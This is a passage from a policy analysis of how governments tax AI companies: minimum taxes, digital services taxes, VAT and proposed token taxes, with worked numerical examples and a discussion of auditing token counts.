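| 2023, for Pillar Two | about 9% |
| 2024 | 6.5% to 8.1% |
| 2026, actual effect in 2024 | 2.4% to 3.4% |
| 2026, expected yearly effect | 3.2% to 5.4% |

Michel collected the earlier figures as evidence that the OECD oversold the tax, and blames the high forecasts on old data that overstated profit shifting and an assumption that nearly every country would join. The OECD (2026) forecast in the last row allows for the side-by-side agreement. Comparing a first year with a forecast for a mature system is somewhat unfair, since not all of the more than 60 countries and territories that have now adopted the rules had started applying them in 2024.

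Even the figure for 2024 is an estimate, because nobody has added up the receipts. *MNE responses to the global minimum tax*, an OECD working paper, compares multinationals just above the €750m revenue threshold with others just below it, before and after the tax began. Effective tax rates rose more in the group above the threshold, and the paper uses the difference to estimate tax receipts. This is a sensible way to separate the effect of the tax from other changes in the economy, but it is less reliable for the largest companies, since a group with €800m of revenue may behave very differently from Alphabet.

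The same comparison found no significant fall in investment or employment. Michel replies that one year is too short, and that applying recent research on tax and investment to the 1.7-point rise in effective rates implies an eventual 8% fall in investment. He is right that one year is too short, especially as companies' first returns for 2024 were not due until mid-2026. The 8% estimate is harder to reconcile with his own argument that the exclusion currently shields most physical investment. A data centre that earns less than 7.4% of its book value incurs no top-up tax, so the tax gives its owner no reason to invest less in it.

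### CAMT starts from book profit and takes the deductions back

The US corporate alternative minimum tax (CAMT), which took effect in 2023, applies to companies whose adjusted book profit averages more than $1bn a year over three years. If 15% of a company's adjusted book profit exceeds its ordinary tax, the company pays the difference on top of its ordinary tax. The extra is partly an advance payment, because the company can set it against ordinary tax in later years when ordinary tax exceeds the minimum.

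What the tax catches depends on the adjustments to book profit. Most importantly for AI, the company replaces the equipment depreciation in its books with the deduction from its tax return. The example company therefore adds $6bn of book depreciation back to its $6bn book profit and subtracts its $30bn tax deduction. Its adjusted profit is minus $18bn, the same as its tax loss. It owes no CAMT, and it can use the loss to cancel up to 80% of its adjusted profit in a later year.

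Congress adjusted CAMT for depreciation when it passed the tax in 2022. The reason was the same as under Pillar Two, because a minimum tax on unadjusted book profit would have cancelled much of the incentive to invest that Congress had written into the ordinary tax. Pillar Two preserves such incentives by treating postponed tax as paid, while CAMT leaves the profit on which tax is postponed out of its base. Congress's estimators first expected CAMT to raise $313bn over ten years, then $222bn after late changes, including the one for depreciation.

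CAMT still catches companies with a different mix of costs. If the example company bought no servers and went on renting its compute, its book profit would be $12bn. Its tax deduction for pay in shares would be $10.5bn, compared with an expense of $6bn in its books, so its taxable profit would be $7.5bn and its ordinary tax $1.575bn. CAMT is stricter than Pillar Two here because it has no adjustment for pay in shares. The minimum would therefore be 15% of $12bn, or $1.8bn, and the company would owe another $225m.

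Research costs could also trigger CAMT until the Treasury intervened. The 2025 tax law's deductions for past research reduced ordinary tax but did not count under CAMT. Meta took a $15.9bn accounting charge in the third quarter of 2025, chiefly because it expected the minimum tax to keep it from benefiting from future deductions. In February 2026 the Treasury let companies subtract certain past research costs from the CAMT base as well. In June 2025 it had already given companies near the threshold an easier way to show that they were below it.

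In September 2025 the Treasury also let companies leave out unrealised gains and losses on some assets that they record at market value, which spared companies holding large amounts of bitcoin from tax on coins they had not sold. For shares in other companies, the 2022 law already limited what counts, generally to dividends and gains that the ordinary tax would also reach. Most of Amazon's gains on Anthropic should therefore stay outside CAMT until Amazon sells. Gains that a company records outside net income, like those on Amazon's debt securities, are not counted either.

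This protects companies from paying cash tax on a price that may fall. But it means a tax on book profit no longer covers one of the largest differences between book and taxable profit at the companies that finance AI.

It is hard to tell how much CAMT has raised, because the Treasury's monthly accounts combine it with the rest of the corporate tax. Company reports suggest that it does not reach much of the biggest companies' book profit. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had $414bn of US book profit in 2025. A 15% tax on all of it would have been $62bn. By ITEP's figures, their total federal income tax for the year was about $18bn, including any CAMT.

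### The American tax on profit abroad

Since 2018 the United States has also taxed American companies on their foreign subsidiaries' income, whether or not the subsidiaries pay it out. The tax was known as GILTI, for global intangible low-taxed income. Congress aimed it at profit from intangible assets such as patents and software, and let companies exclude a 10% return on their tangible assets abroad. The rate was 10.5%.

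The 2025 tax law renamed the base "net CFC tested income", or NCTI. A CFC is a foreign company under American control. From 2026 the rate is 12.6%, and companies can credit 90% of the foreign tax they pay, so a group whose foreign profit is taxed at an average rate of 14% owes nothing more. The law also abolished the exclusion for tangible assets.

The zero-tax subsidiary earns $2bn of profit. Suppose a second one earns the same amount from software and has no equipment.

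| Tax on $2bn of profit in a zero-tax country | With $20bn of servers | With no tangible assets |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar Two, 2026 | $78m | $300m |
| Pillar Two, from 2033 | $150m | $300m |
| US tax, before 2026 | $0 | $210m |
| US tax, 2026 | $252m | $252m |

The old American tax collected nothing from the data centre. The new one collects more than three times as much from it as Pillar Two does, but somewhat less from the software profit. When an American company calculates this income, it also has to deduct the cost of servers abroad over several years, whereas it could deduct the cost of servers at home at once. So although Pillar Two encourages a group to put servers in the same country as its low-taxed profit, the American rules now give an American group less reason to do so.

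However, American companies can combine their income from different countries, which Pillar Two does not allow. If the group also earned $2bn in a country with a 25% tax rate, it would pay $500m there and could credit $450m of that against its American tax. The American tax on the combined $4bn would be $504m before the credit and $54m after it, compared with $252m if the group had only the zero-tax subsidiary. This supports critics of the side-by-side agreement, because a group with enough profit in high-tax countries can still pay little tax on its profits in a tax haven.

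A domestic top-up closes much of that gap. Suppose the zero-tax country adopts one and collects $78m from the subsidiary with the servers. If the group has no high-taxed income to combine with the subsidiary's, it can credit $70.2m against its American tax, which falls from $252m to $181.8m. The group pays $7.8m more in total, and the US Treasury collects $70.2m less.

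## Can a tax on sales stand in for a tax on profit?

The foreign country where the example company makes $4bn of sales collects almost nothing from it under tax treaties or minimum taxes, because both depend on where the group has staff, equipment or recorded profit. Sales are much easier to locate, and customers rarely move to reduce their supplier's tax. Several governments have therefore stopped trying to measure the profit foreign technology companies make from their residents and tax the revenue instead. A digital services tax (DST) takes a few per cent of a large digital company's revenue from users in one country, with no deduction for costs. Tax treaties mostly limit taxes on income, and governments argue that a tax on revenue falls outside them.

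A 3% DST on the $4bn would raise $120m, close to the $150m the country would get by taxing a tenth of the group's book profit at 25%. A DST therefore looks like a reasonable substitute for this company, but it could be a poor one for a company with a different profit margin.

### What a revenue tax takes from profit

If a company's profit is a fraction *m* of its sales, a revenue tax at rate *t* takes *t*/*m* of that profit. The example company's book margin is 15%, so a 3% tax takes 3/15, or 20%, of its book profit.

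| Margin on the $4bn of sales | Profit before the tax | 3% revenue tax | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1.2bn | $120m | 10% |
| 15% | $600m | $120m | 20% |
| 12% | $480m | $120m | 25% |
| 3% | $120m | $120m | 100% |
| −5% | −$200m | $120m | The loss grows to $320m |

A 3% revenue tax collects the same amount as a 25% profit tax only when the profit margin is 12%. Under a revenue tax, the companies with the most rent pay the smallest share of their profit, and a company that barely covers its costs can lose its entire profit. On the $100 server that earns a normal return of 8%, a 3% revenue tax costs the owner $3.24 and cuts the return to less than 5%, compared with 6.4% under a 20% profit tax.

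Companies can usually deduct a DST from their taxable profit. At a 21% profit tax rate, the deduction would reduce the cost of the $120m DST to about $95m. The example company already has a tax loss, so the deduction would save it nothing this year.

On the other hand, a digital services tax (DST) doesn't require anyone to estimate how long a chip lasts. If chips were assumed to last three years instead of five, the country would have received nothing under Pillar One, the stalled plan to share out profit, but the DST would still have raised $120m. Full expensing, pay in shares and the price of a licence held in Ireland don't affect the DST either. OpenAI lost money on $10bn of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but it would have owed $300m for that quarter if every country had charged a 3% DST on all of OpenAI's sales there.

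### Britain, France and Austria

DSTs cover only certain services, and only large groups.

| | Britain | France | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Services | Search engines, social media, online marketplaces | Platforms that connect users, targeted advertising, sale of user data for advertising | Online advertising |
| Worldwide revenue needed | £500m from these services | €750m from these services | €750m from all business |
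| Local revenue needed | £25m | €25m | €25m of online advertising |

The thresholds spare small companies the paperwork and keep most domestic ones out of the tax. Britain also exempts the first £25m of local revenue, so a group that barely exceeds the threshold owes very little.

The three countries locate users in different ways. Britain lets a group use whatever information it holds about where its users normally are, and make reasonable adjustments, according to the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025). Britain halves its charge if a British buyer and a foreign seller meet on a marketplace and the seller's country has a similar tax. Austria taxes an advertisement that appears on a device with an Austrian internet address and is aimed at Austrian users. France multiplies the group's worldwide revenue by the French share of activity, such as the share of advertisements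 shown to people in France. If 8% of the example company's activity took place in the foreign country, a similar formula would tax 8% of its $40bn of sales, or $3.2bn, although customers there paid $4bn.

Britain lets a group whose margin on the taxed service is below 2.5% pay 80% of that margin instead of 2% of revenue. At a margin of 1% it pays 0.8% of revenue, and if it makes a loss it pays nothing. So a loss-making AI lab would owe tax under a French or Austrian design but not under the British one.

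The concession brings back the problem of dividing costs. If Britain extended its tax to AI models, dividing profit in proportion to sales would give the example company's AI business a margin of 15% and a tax bill of about $80m on its $4bn of sales. Charging all computing costs to AI would give it a margin of minus 2.5% and no tax bill.

### Do sales of AI models count?

The example company would currently owe none of the three taxes, because it sells tokens and software. TaxWatch, a British research group that supports the DST, notes that the British definition excludes cloud data services. The French and Austrian taxes do not cover fees for using a model either.

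These taxes do reach AI that earns money in other ways. When Google answers a search with AI-written text and sells an advertisement beside it, the revenue counts as search engine revenue. Meta's AI systems choose which advertisements people see, and Britain taxes the revenue because Meta runs social networks. A chatbot that looks up web pages is harder to classify. *Investigation into the Digital Services Tax* (2022), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes a search engine as a service whose core purpose is to let users search for web pages or information across the internet. A chatbot's owner could argue that most people use it to write and program. If the owner sold advertisements aimed at French or Austrian users, those countries could tax the revenue without deciding whether the chatbot is a search engine.

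The tax also depends on how middlemen are classified. If Britain counted a cloud marketplace that sells AI labs' tokens as an online marketplace, the tax would apply to the cloud company's commission rather than the full price of the tokens. On $4bn of sales with a 10% commission, the bill would be $8m instead of $80m. If the cloud company resold the tokens in its own name, it would be a direct seller and probably owe nothing. The National Audit Office warned that "relatively subtle distinctions" in a business model can put revenue inside or outside the tax.

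In September 2026 about twenty campaign groups asked the British government to widen the definitions in its digital services tax to include AI companies. Their letter, published as Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), pointed out that Italy and Malaysia had already expanded the scope or rate of their taxes, and that France and Poland were considering it.

On November 21, European Council President António Costa proposed the largest plan of 2026, an EU-wide 3% tax on online advertising, marketplaces and the sale of user data, but not AI models. It would cover groups with more than €750m of worldwide revenue and €50m of digital revenue in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax*. The European Commission expects the tax to raise about €5.9bn a year, which implies roughly €197bn of taxed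 revenue. The money would go to the EU's own budget, and companies would still owe the national taxes.

### What the British tax has raised

Britain's digital services tax began in April 2020. For its first year the tax authority, HMRC, forecast £275m and collected £358m, 30% more. HMRC had cut its forecast by 20% because it expected companies to find ways to reduce their bills, but it saw none do so. Without that cut, the forecast would have been about £344m.

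The forecasts for individual companies had large errors that don't show in the total. Of the 20 groups that HMRC expected to pay, 11 paid nothing, and another paid almost five times the amount forecast. Six groups that were not in the forecast registered and paid. HMRC attributed much of this to the pandemic, which hurt travel sites and helped online marketplaces.

Eighteen groups paid the UK's digital services tax (DST) in its first year, and five of them paid 90% of the total. The National Audit Office found that 13 of the 18 paid more DST than corporation tax, the British tax on company profit. Together they paid £358m in DST and £351m in corporation tax, so a 2% charge on part of their revenue raised about as much as the tax on their profit.

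Revenue has grown quickly since then.

| Financial year in which HMRC received the money | DST revenue |
|---|---|
| 2021–22 | £380m |
| 2022–23 | £576m |
| 2023–24 | £678m |
| 2024–25 | £808m |
| 2025–26 | £944m |

The last figure comes from Bloomberg Law's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026), and the others from the government's review. At a 2% rate, £944m implies at least £47bn of taxed revenue. Bloomberg Tax's *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises* (2026) reports that 32 groups paid the tax in 2025–26, up from 28 a year earlier. The tax still raises only about 1% as much as corporation tax.

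France's digital services tax raised $866m in 2024, according to CCIA (2026), a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Austria's raises a little over €100m a year from a much smaller market.

The British tax was also cheap to set up, at £6.3m. The government's review reports that HMRC has found no avoidance or fraud, and explains that a revenue tax is harder to reduce because companies have no cost deductions to manipulate. That explanation is plausible, but HMRC told the National Audit Office in 2022 that it had not yet audited the data behind any group's return, so the lack of findings may partly reflect limited checking. The British tax also covers services with established definitions and a small number of well-known payers, and AI sales would have neither at first.

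### Who gets the bill

Amazon, Apple and Google said they would pass on the British tax. Amazon raised the fees it charges British sellers by 2% in September 2020. That November, Google began adding 2% to the cost of advertisements shown in Britain and 5% to those shown in Austria.

Suppose a seller pays Amazon a 15% fee on a £100 sale, and Amazon raises that fee from £15 to £15.30 to cover Britain's 2% digital services tax (DST). Amazon then owes 30.6p in tax on the fee, and the seller has covered 30p of it. Amazon owes no DST when it sells its own stock, because the tax exempts a retailer's direct sales. The tax can therefore raise small sellers' costs without raising Amazon's costs on the goods it sells in competition with them.

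It is less clear who bears the tax on advertising, because Google sells much of it by auction. If a business keeps its total budget at £1,000, about £980 goes to bids and £20 to the 2% surcharge. Google still receives £1,000 but pays about £20 of it in tax, so Google bears the whole tax even though the surcharge appears on the advertiser's invoice. If the business raises its budget to £1,020 to buy the same advertisements, the business bears the tax.

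The best-known estimate is a 2019 forecast by the accounting firm Deloitte, which predicted that consumers would bear 55% of the cost of France's tax, businesses using the platforms 40%, and the large internet companies only 5%. The forecast came from an economic model rather than from prices observed after the tax began. The British government accepts in its review that some companies raised their prices, but notes that British online advertising grew from £23.5bn in 2021 to more than £35bn in 2024. Advertising also grew in countries without a DST, so this growth doesn't show what would have happened in Britain without one. The announced fees are good evidence that companies try to pass the tax on, but weaker evidence that they succeed.

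### Tariffs as a reply

American governments of both parties have treated DSTs as taxes on American companies. In January 2021 the US government concluded that Britain's DST was unreasonable or discriminatory, which allowed it to impose tariffs in response. That October it agreed not to, on the understanding that Pillar One would replace the DSTs. Pillar One then stalled, which removed the basis for the agreement. Countries have since asked the OECD to plan further work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

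India ended its 2% tax on e-commerce in August 2024 and its 6% tax on online advertising in April 2025, the second under the threat of American tariffs. Canada's 3% tax covered digital revenue going back to 2022, so the first payments, due on June 30, 2025, were to include several years of tax. President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on June 27, and two days later Canada announced that it would repeal it. Canada's parliamentary budget officer had expected the tax to raise C$7.2bn over five years. Google had been adding a 2.5% surcharge to its Canadian advertising since October 2024, so advertisers were paying toward the tax before the repeal.

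Britain kept its digital services tax (DST) in 2025, but American pressure against it grew in 2026. In April, Trump threatened a "big tariff" on Britain (Lacey, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*, 2026). In June, he promised an immediate 100% tariff on any country that charges a DST (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*, 2026). In August, his administration repeated that the threat was "not a bluff", and the British government signalled that it might reconsider the tax (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026). The government also reportedly dropped a separate "warehouse tax" for fear of a trade war (Armstrong, *Warehouse tax 'dropped over fears of Trump trade war'*, 2026).

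The EU, by contrast, is moving toward an EU-wide digital tax. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in late November that the tax had "broad support" among leaders, according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). Governments aim to negotiate the detailed law in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026). The 2018 version failed because member states could not agree.

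Whether the taxes discriminate against American companies depends on whether one looks at who pays or at how the rules are worded. Of the 51 groups covered by the British tax, 32 were American, as were 18 of the 25 that paid in 2023–24, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Digital Services Tax Mainly Hits US Companies, Data Shows* (2025). The rules never mention nationality, and the non-American share of payers has since risen. But few British companies meet the threshold of £500m in revenue from search, social media and marketplaces. Extending the tax to AI models would probably raise the American share, because the leading labs that sell models in Europe are mostly American and the strongest Chinese models are often free to download.

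A single country with a digital services tax (DST) risks US tariffs on exports worth far more than the tax raises. Britain sells about £60bn of goods a year to the United States, more than sixty times what its DST raises. An EU tax would raise more and expose more exports, but the EU can also threaten larger tariffs in return.

### American taxes on the cloud

Some American states and cities tax digital companies' revenue. In 2021 Maryland introduced a tax of 2.5% to 10% on digital advertising revenue, with higher rates for companies with more worldwide revenue. The law barred companies from adding the tax to customers' bills as a separate line. A federal appeals court held in August 2025 that this ban violated the companies' freedom of speech.

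Other American taxes apply to AI more directly. Washington State charges large computing companies, including cloud providers, a surcharge on their receipts in the state. In 2026 it raised the rate from 1.22% to 7.5% and the maximum from $9m to $75m a year. At the new rate, the example company would owe $37.5m on $500m of Washington receipts, whether or not it made a profit. It would reach the maximum at $1bn, so companies with receipts above that level pay a smaller share of them.

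Chicago taxes customers who lease goods, and it counts using someone else's computer over the internet as a lease. The definition covers customers who enter data into a provider's machine and retrieve information from it, which seems to fit a person typing a question to a chatbot or a program buying tokens. The city raised the rate from 9% to 11% in 2025 and to 15% in 2026. It expected the first increase to bring in $128m, which implies about $6.4bn of leases. At 11%, the whole tax would then raise about $700m a year, including tax on rented cars and machinery.

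The customer owes the tax, and the provider collects it. A Chicago firm that spends $1m a year on tokens owes another $150,000. A firm with offices in several cities can generally limit the tax to use inside Chicago, so it has a reason to record where its staff use the software. A city can therefore tax AI use on its own and without defining AI, though a 15% tax gives customers a reason to do their computing elsewhere.

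About half the states also charge sales tax on software that customers use online. Texas treats it as data processing and taxes four-fifths of the price at 6.25%, an effective rate of 5%. Maryland began charging 3% on data and information technology services in July 2025 and expected to raise close to $500m in the first year. Ramzanali lists sales taxes on digital goods and taxes on cloud computing among the options for taxing AI. Governments have the most experience with these options, but they tax what customers spend and don't measure the seller's profit.

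### Why VAT gives the tax back to businesses

About 170 countries have a value-added tax (VAT), which is also a tax on sales. It differs from a digital services tax in how it treats sales between businesses. Each business charges VAT to its customers, subtracts the VAT it has paid to its suppliers, and sends the government the difference. Households cannot subtract the VAT they pay, so VAT is in effect a tax on what households buy.

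Suppose a cloud company sells computing power to an AI lab for $50, the lab sells tokens to a software company for $100, and the software company sells a writing assistant to a household for $150.

| Seller | Price | 20% VAT charged | VAT subtracted | VAT sent to the government | 3% revenue tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | $50 | $10 | $0 | $10 | $1.50 |
| AI lab | $100 | $20 | $10 | $10 | $3.00 |
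| Software company | $150 | $30 | $20 | $10 | $4.50 |
| **Total** | | | | **$30** | **$9.00** |

The VAT is 20% of what the household pays, however many companies are involved. The revenue tax is 6%, twice the official rate, because the price of the computing appears in all three companies' sales. If one company did everything, the VAT would still be $30 but the revenue tax would fall to $4.50. A broad DST on AI would therefore favour companies that own their data centres, models and products. The British government's review acknowledges that a DST can apply at several points in a supply chain without relief, and gives this as one reason for the tax's low rate and narrow scope. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, makes the same objection to taxing the inputs to AI.

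A government could let business customers reclaim a DST too, but it would then lose most of the revenue. If three-quarters of the example company's $4bn of sales were to businesses, a creditable 3% tax would raise only $30m instead of $120m, and it would amount to a small VAT on households. The DST has no credit because it is meant to stand in for a tax on the seller's profit, which comes from businesses as well as households.

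VAT already applies to AI sold from abroad. In the EU, a foreign company that sells subscriptions to consumers charges the VAT rate of each customer's country, and can pay it all through a single registration in one member state. These one-stop registrations brought in about €33bn in 2024, although most of that came from goods. A business customer normally calculates the VAT on an imported service itself and subtracts the same amount on the same return.

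Indonesia makes foreign digital companies collect its VAT. It raised about 34 trillion rupiah (roughly $2bn) this way from 2020 to late 2025, and added OpenAI to its list of collectors near the end of that period. In October 2026 it was adopting another collection mechanism for foreign digital transactions, according to Lie and Anggaraita (2026), in *Indonesian roundup*.

If the foreign country charged 20% VAT on the example company's $4bn of sales, and three-quarters of those sales were to businesses, it would collect $800m and the business customers would reclaim $600m. The remaining $200m is more than the $120m a DST would raise. But VAT is added to the price, and a local competitor's sales would be taxed at the same rate. VAT is not meant to tax the foreign company's profit, which helps explain why countries can charge it on American services with much less risk of tariffs. Sean Bray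 of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Government that countries should extend VAT to the digital services it does not yet cover before they create a tax on AI.

Most VAT systems exempt insurance, banking and health care, so firms in those industries charge customers no VAT and cannot reclaim the VAT they pay to suppliers. In a country with a 20% rate, the insurer that replaced 100 claims staff with $2m of model use would owe $400,000 of VAT on the model, having paid none on the wages. VAT therefore already works as a tax on replacing staff with purchased AI in those industries, though an insurer that ran a downloaded model on its own servers would pay it only on the equipment and electricity.

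## Can AI tokens be counted and taxed?

VAT and digital services taxes depend on what customers pay. A tax on tokens can work the same way, as a percentage of their price, or it can be a fixed sum for every million tokens, regardless of price. People call both designs a "token tax", but as AI gets cheaper, the tax per token falls only under the percentage design.

### A fixed sum or a share of the price

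The US federal tax on petrol is a fixed 18.4 cents a gallon. Petrol costs more than it did when Congress last raised the rate in 1993, so the tax now takes a smaller share of the price. A fixed tax per token would probably take a growing share, because the price of a given quality of AI has tended to fall.

The example company sells 10 quadrillion tokens at an average of $3 per million. A tax of 50 cents per million would cost it $5bn, or 17% of the price. If the price fell to 30 cents, the same tax would be 167% of the price. If the company then sold ten times as many tokens, it would still have $30bn of AI sales but owe $50bn in tax.

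The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a fixed tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens. He expects it to raise billions of dollars a year and push operators of large models to be more efficient, according to CryptoNewz's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator who was running for the US Senate, proposed a fee on companies' use of AI, which the newsletter The AI Daily Brief puts at a fraction of a cent per token. That fraction would have to be tiny, because even a thousandth of a cent per token is $10 per million, more than three times the example company's price. Cuban's upper limit is a twenty-thousandth of a cent per token.

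Others prefer a percentage tax. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, suggested a 10% surcharge on token charges, roughly the employer payroll tax rate, with the money reserved for displaced workers. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models and called it a "reasonable solution to the problem", though against his own financial interest. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage surcharge, using 10% as an illustration, that final consumers would bear but businesses would not.

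| Tax on the example company | At $3 per million tokens | At 30 cents, same number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban, at 50 cents per million | $5bn | $5bn |
| Weinberg, 10% of token charges | $3bn | $300m |
| Amodei, 3% of model revenue | $900m | $90m |
| Irwin and colleagues, 10%, if a quarter of sales are to households | $750m | $75m |

A government could cut the fixed sum per token every year as prices fell. It would then need an official average price, and the tax would become roughly a percentage of that price.

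Even at a single point in time, a fixed tax per token is a much larger share of the price for some products than for others. At Anthropic's list prices for Claude Fable 5.2, a tax of 50 cents per million tokens would be 1.25% of the price of output, 6.25% of the price of input and 250% of the price of stored input. For a small model whose output sold for 25 cents per million tokens, the tax would be 200%. Customers would have a reason to switch to an expensive model that finished the job in fewer tokens, even if it used more electricity.

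### The Casar bill

The most detailed American proposal, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), combines a token measure with a revenue measure. Rep. Greg Casar of Texas and two other House Democrats introduced the bill, H.R. 10044, on August 6, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. The money it raises would pay for public jobs in fields such as child care and housing.

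The tax would apply to companies that develop, sell access to or modify certain foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a service that tracks legislation, sets out the calculation. Each year a company would work out two amounts and pay the larger:

token amount = 2% × market value of the tokens processed

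sales amount = 3% × (payments for AI services + covered sales to related companies)

The example company's token amount is $0.6bn, on $30bn of tokens, and its sales amount is $0.9bn. If its foreign sales count, it would owe the larger amount, $0.9bn, which is 15% of its book profit.

Because the two rates differ, the token amount is larger only when the tokens a company processes are worth more than one and a half times its AI sales. That could happen at a company that gives a chatbot away or makes heavy use of its own models. The example company would reach that point if it processed another 5 quadrillion tokens for free users and its own staff, valued at the same $3 per million. This assumes that unsold tokens count, as the phrase "tokens processed" suggests.

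The related-company rule is meant to stop AI companies from avoiding the tax by selling tokens to their own subsidiaries. Suppose an AI company sells $10bn worth of tokens to its software subsidiary for $2bn, and the subsidiary builds them into an office program. If only sales to outsiders counted, the AI company would owe nothing on those tokens. Taxing the sale at the group's chosen price would bring in $60m, while taxing it at market value would bring in $300m, so officials would have to check transfer prices again.

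Like a broad DST, the bill might tax the same tokens twice. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026) lists both developers and sellers of access among the taxpayers. If a customer paid a cloud marketplace $100 and the marketplace passed $90 to the AI lab, a 3% tax on both payments would total $5.70. Treasury would write the detailed rules and would have to decide whether to prevent this.

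Both rates would rise with unemployment. The bill uses U-4, a US unemployment rate that also counts people who have given up looking for work. The rates would be 2% and 3% while U-4 was 5% or less. U-4 does not show why people are out of work. It jumped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and a similar shock would raise the tax even on AI companies that had not displaced any workers. Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, but an ordinary recession might not qualify. U-4 also might not capture the harm the bill is meant to address, because a claims clerk who loses an $80,000 job and finds one at $40,000 still counts as employed.

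### What counts as one token?

According to Leddy, the bill defines tokens as discrete units of data, which could describe almost anything in a computer. In practice, each AI company decides what counts as a token. A program called a tokenizer splits text into pieces from a fixed list, and a longer list with more whole words produces fewer pieces. Irwin and colleagues therefore reject a single rate for all models. They worry little about differences between tokenizers, because a tax would encourage companies to use fewer tokens and so less energy.

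Irwin and colleagues see differences between languages as a more serious problem. Companies usually build the list of possible tokens from text that is largely English, so words in less common languages tend to break into more pieces. If a sentence took 20 tokens in English and 60 in Burmese, the Burmese speaker would pay three times as much under a fixed tax per token. A percentage tax would not fix this, since the Burmese speaker already pays three times as much for the sentence. Irwin and colleagues suggest a separate rate for each language, but officials would then need rules for conversations that mix languages and would have to revise the rates whenever a company changed its tokenizer.

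Stored input makes a much larger difference to the count. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, rereading its instructions and files at each one. Suppose an agent loads 100,000 tokens of material, rereads all of it in each of 100 steps, and writes 1,000 tokens per step.

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 100,000 | $8 | $0.80 |
| Stored input, reread | 10,000,000 | $0.20 | $2.00 |
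| Output | 100,000 | $40 | $4.00 |
| **Total** | **10,200,000** | | **$6.80** |

A tax of 50 cents per million on all these tokens would be $5.10, equal to 75% of the customer's bill. If stored input were exempt, the tax would be 10 cents. The tax on one task could therefore vary fifty-fold under a law that taxed "tokens" without specifying whether stored input counts. If stored input made up 80% of the example company's volume, exempting it would reduce the company's fixed tax from $5bn to $1bn.

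Hidden reasoning makes it easy for a company to change which tokens it bills for. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning that the customer never sees and a 300-token answer. At $40 per million tokens, the bill is 21.2 cents. The company could instead charge only for the answer, at about $707 per million. The customer would still pay 21.2 cents, but the number of billed tokens would fall by 94%, and so would the revenue from a fixed tax per billed token.

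Images and video have no natural token. A model may divide a photograph into a few hundred pieces or a few thousand, depending on how much detail it keeps, and many image services charge by the picture. Text services could also switch to charging by the month, by the completed task or in credits they define themselves. A government could instead tax characters of text, which companies cannot redefine, but this would leave out the model's reasoning and pictures and ignore the differences between languages.

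Most of these difficulties disappear if the tax is a percentage of the bill. The 10% surcharge on the agent's task is 68 cents whether or not stored input counts, and the surcharge on the answer is 2.1 cents under either price list. For a company that sells all its tokens, the surcharge amounts to a tax on AI revenue, which Ramzanali lists as a separate option from a token tax. A government could collect it without defining a token, but would still have to decide which sales count as AI sales.

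### Can an outsider check the count?

A government needs to count tokens if it charges a fixed sum per token, or if it wants to tax tokens that nobody buys. At present it would mostly have to trust the AI company's count. Irwin and colleagues explain that only the company can see the whole process by which a model produces an answer, which lets it misreport the number of tokens.

A company can misreport its token count because the same text can be split into tokens in several valid ways. A tokenizer's vocabulary usually includes single letters as well as longer pieces, so the word "tokenizer" could be two tokens, "token" and "izer", or nine separate letters. Someone who sees only the finished text cannot tell which split the model produced. A company can also run a cheaper model than the one it reports, or misstate the amount of hidden reasoning.

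Researchers have mainly studied these tricks as ways to overcharge customers by inflating the count. A fixed tax gives companies a reason to report too few tokens to the government. A company that did both would leave conflicting records, which a tax inspector could find by comparing its return with a sample of its customers' invoices. That check works for business customers who pay by the token, but not for subscriptions and free chatbots, where no invoice lists a token count.

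Irwin and colleagues propose three stages of audit, with the cloud company that runs the AI lab's model acting for the government:

| Stage | What happens | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check | The cloud company logs tokens, and officials compare the log with the lab's own report | A reliable way to verify tokens without access to the model |
| Standard rate | If the check fails, the lab pays for the average number of tokens that its type of model uses | Proof of which model ran, and up-to-date averages |
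| Inspection | If the standard rate fails too, auditors examine how the model produces its answers | Companies' consent, or a law that compels them |

Cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use and whether they use it to train models or to run them, so a lab that reported a tenth of the tokens its chip time could produce would look suspicious. But the comparison is rough, because the number of tokens per chip-hour varies with the model and with how many requests the chip handles at once.

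The cloud company may also be a poor auditor. Google runs its own models on its own servers, and Irwin and colleagues would place the same duties on such a combined company, which would then audit itself. Amazon and Alphabet own stakes in Anthropic and sell its models, so they have a financial interest in the token count they would check.

The standard rate is modeled on Norway's oil tax, which relies on official prices. An independent commission would publish the average number of tokens per request for each type of model. But requests to the same model vary far more than barrels of oil do. If the average were 5,000 tokens, a lab that mostly answered short questions might pay tax on ten times the tokens it used. A lab whose agents processed 10 million tokens per task could report 5,000 and pass the test.

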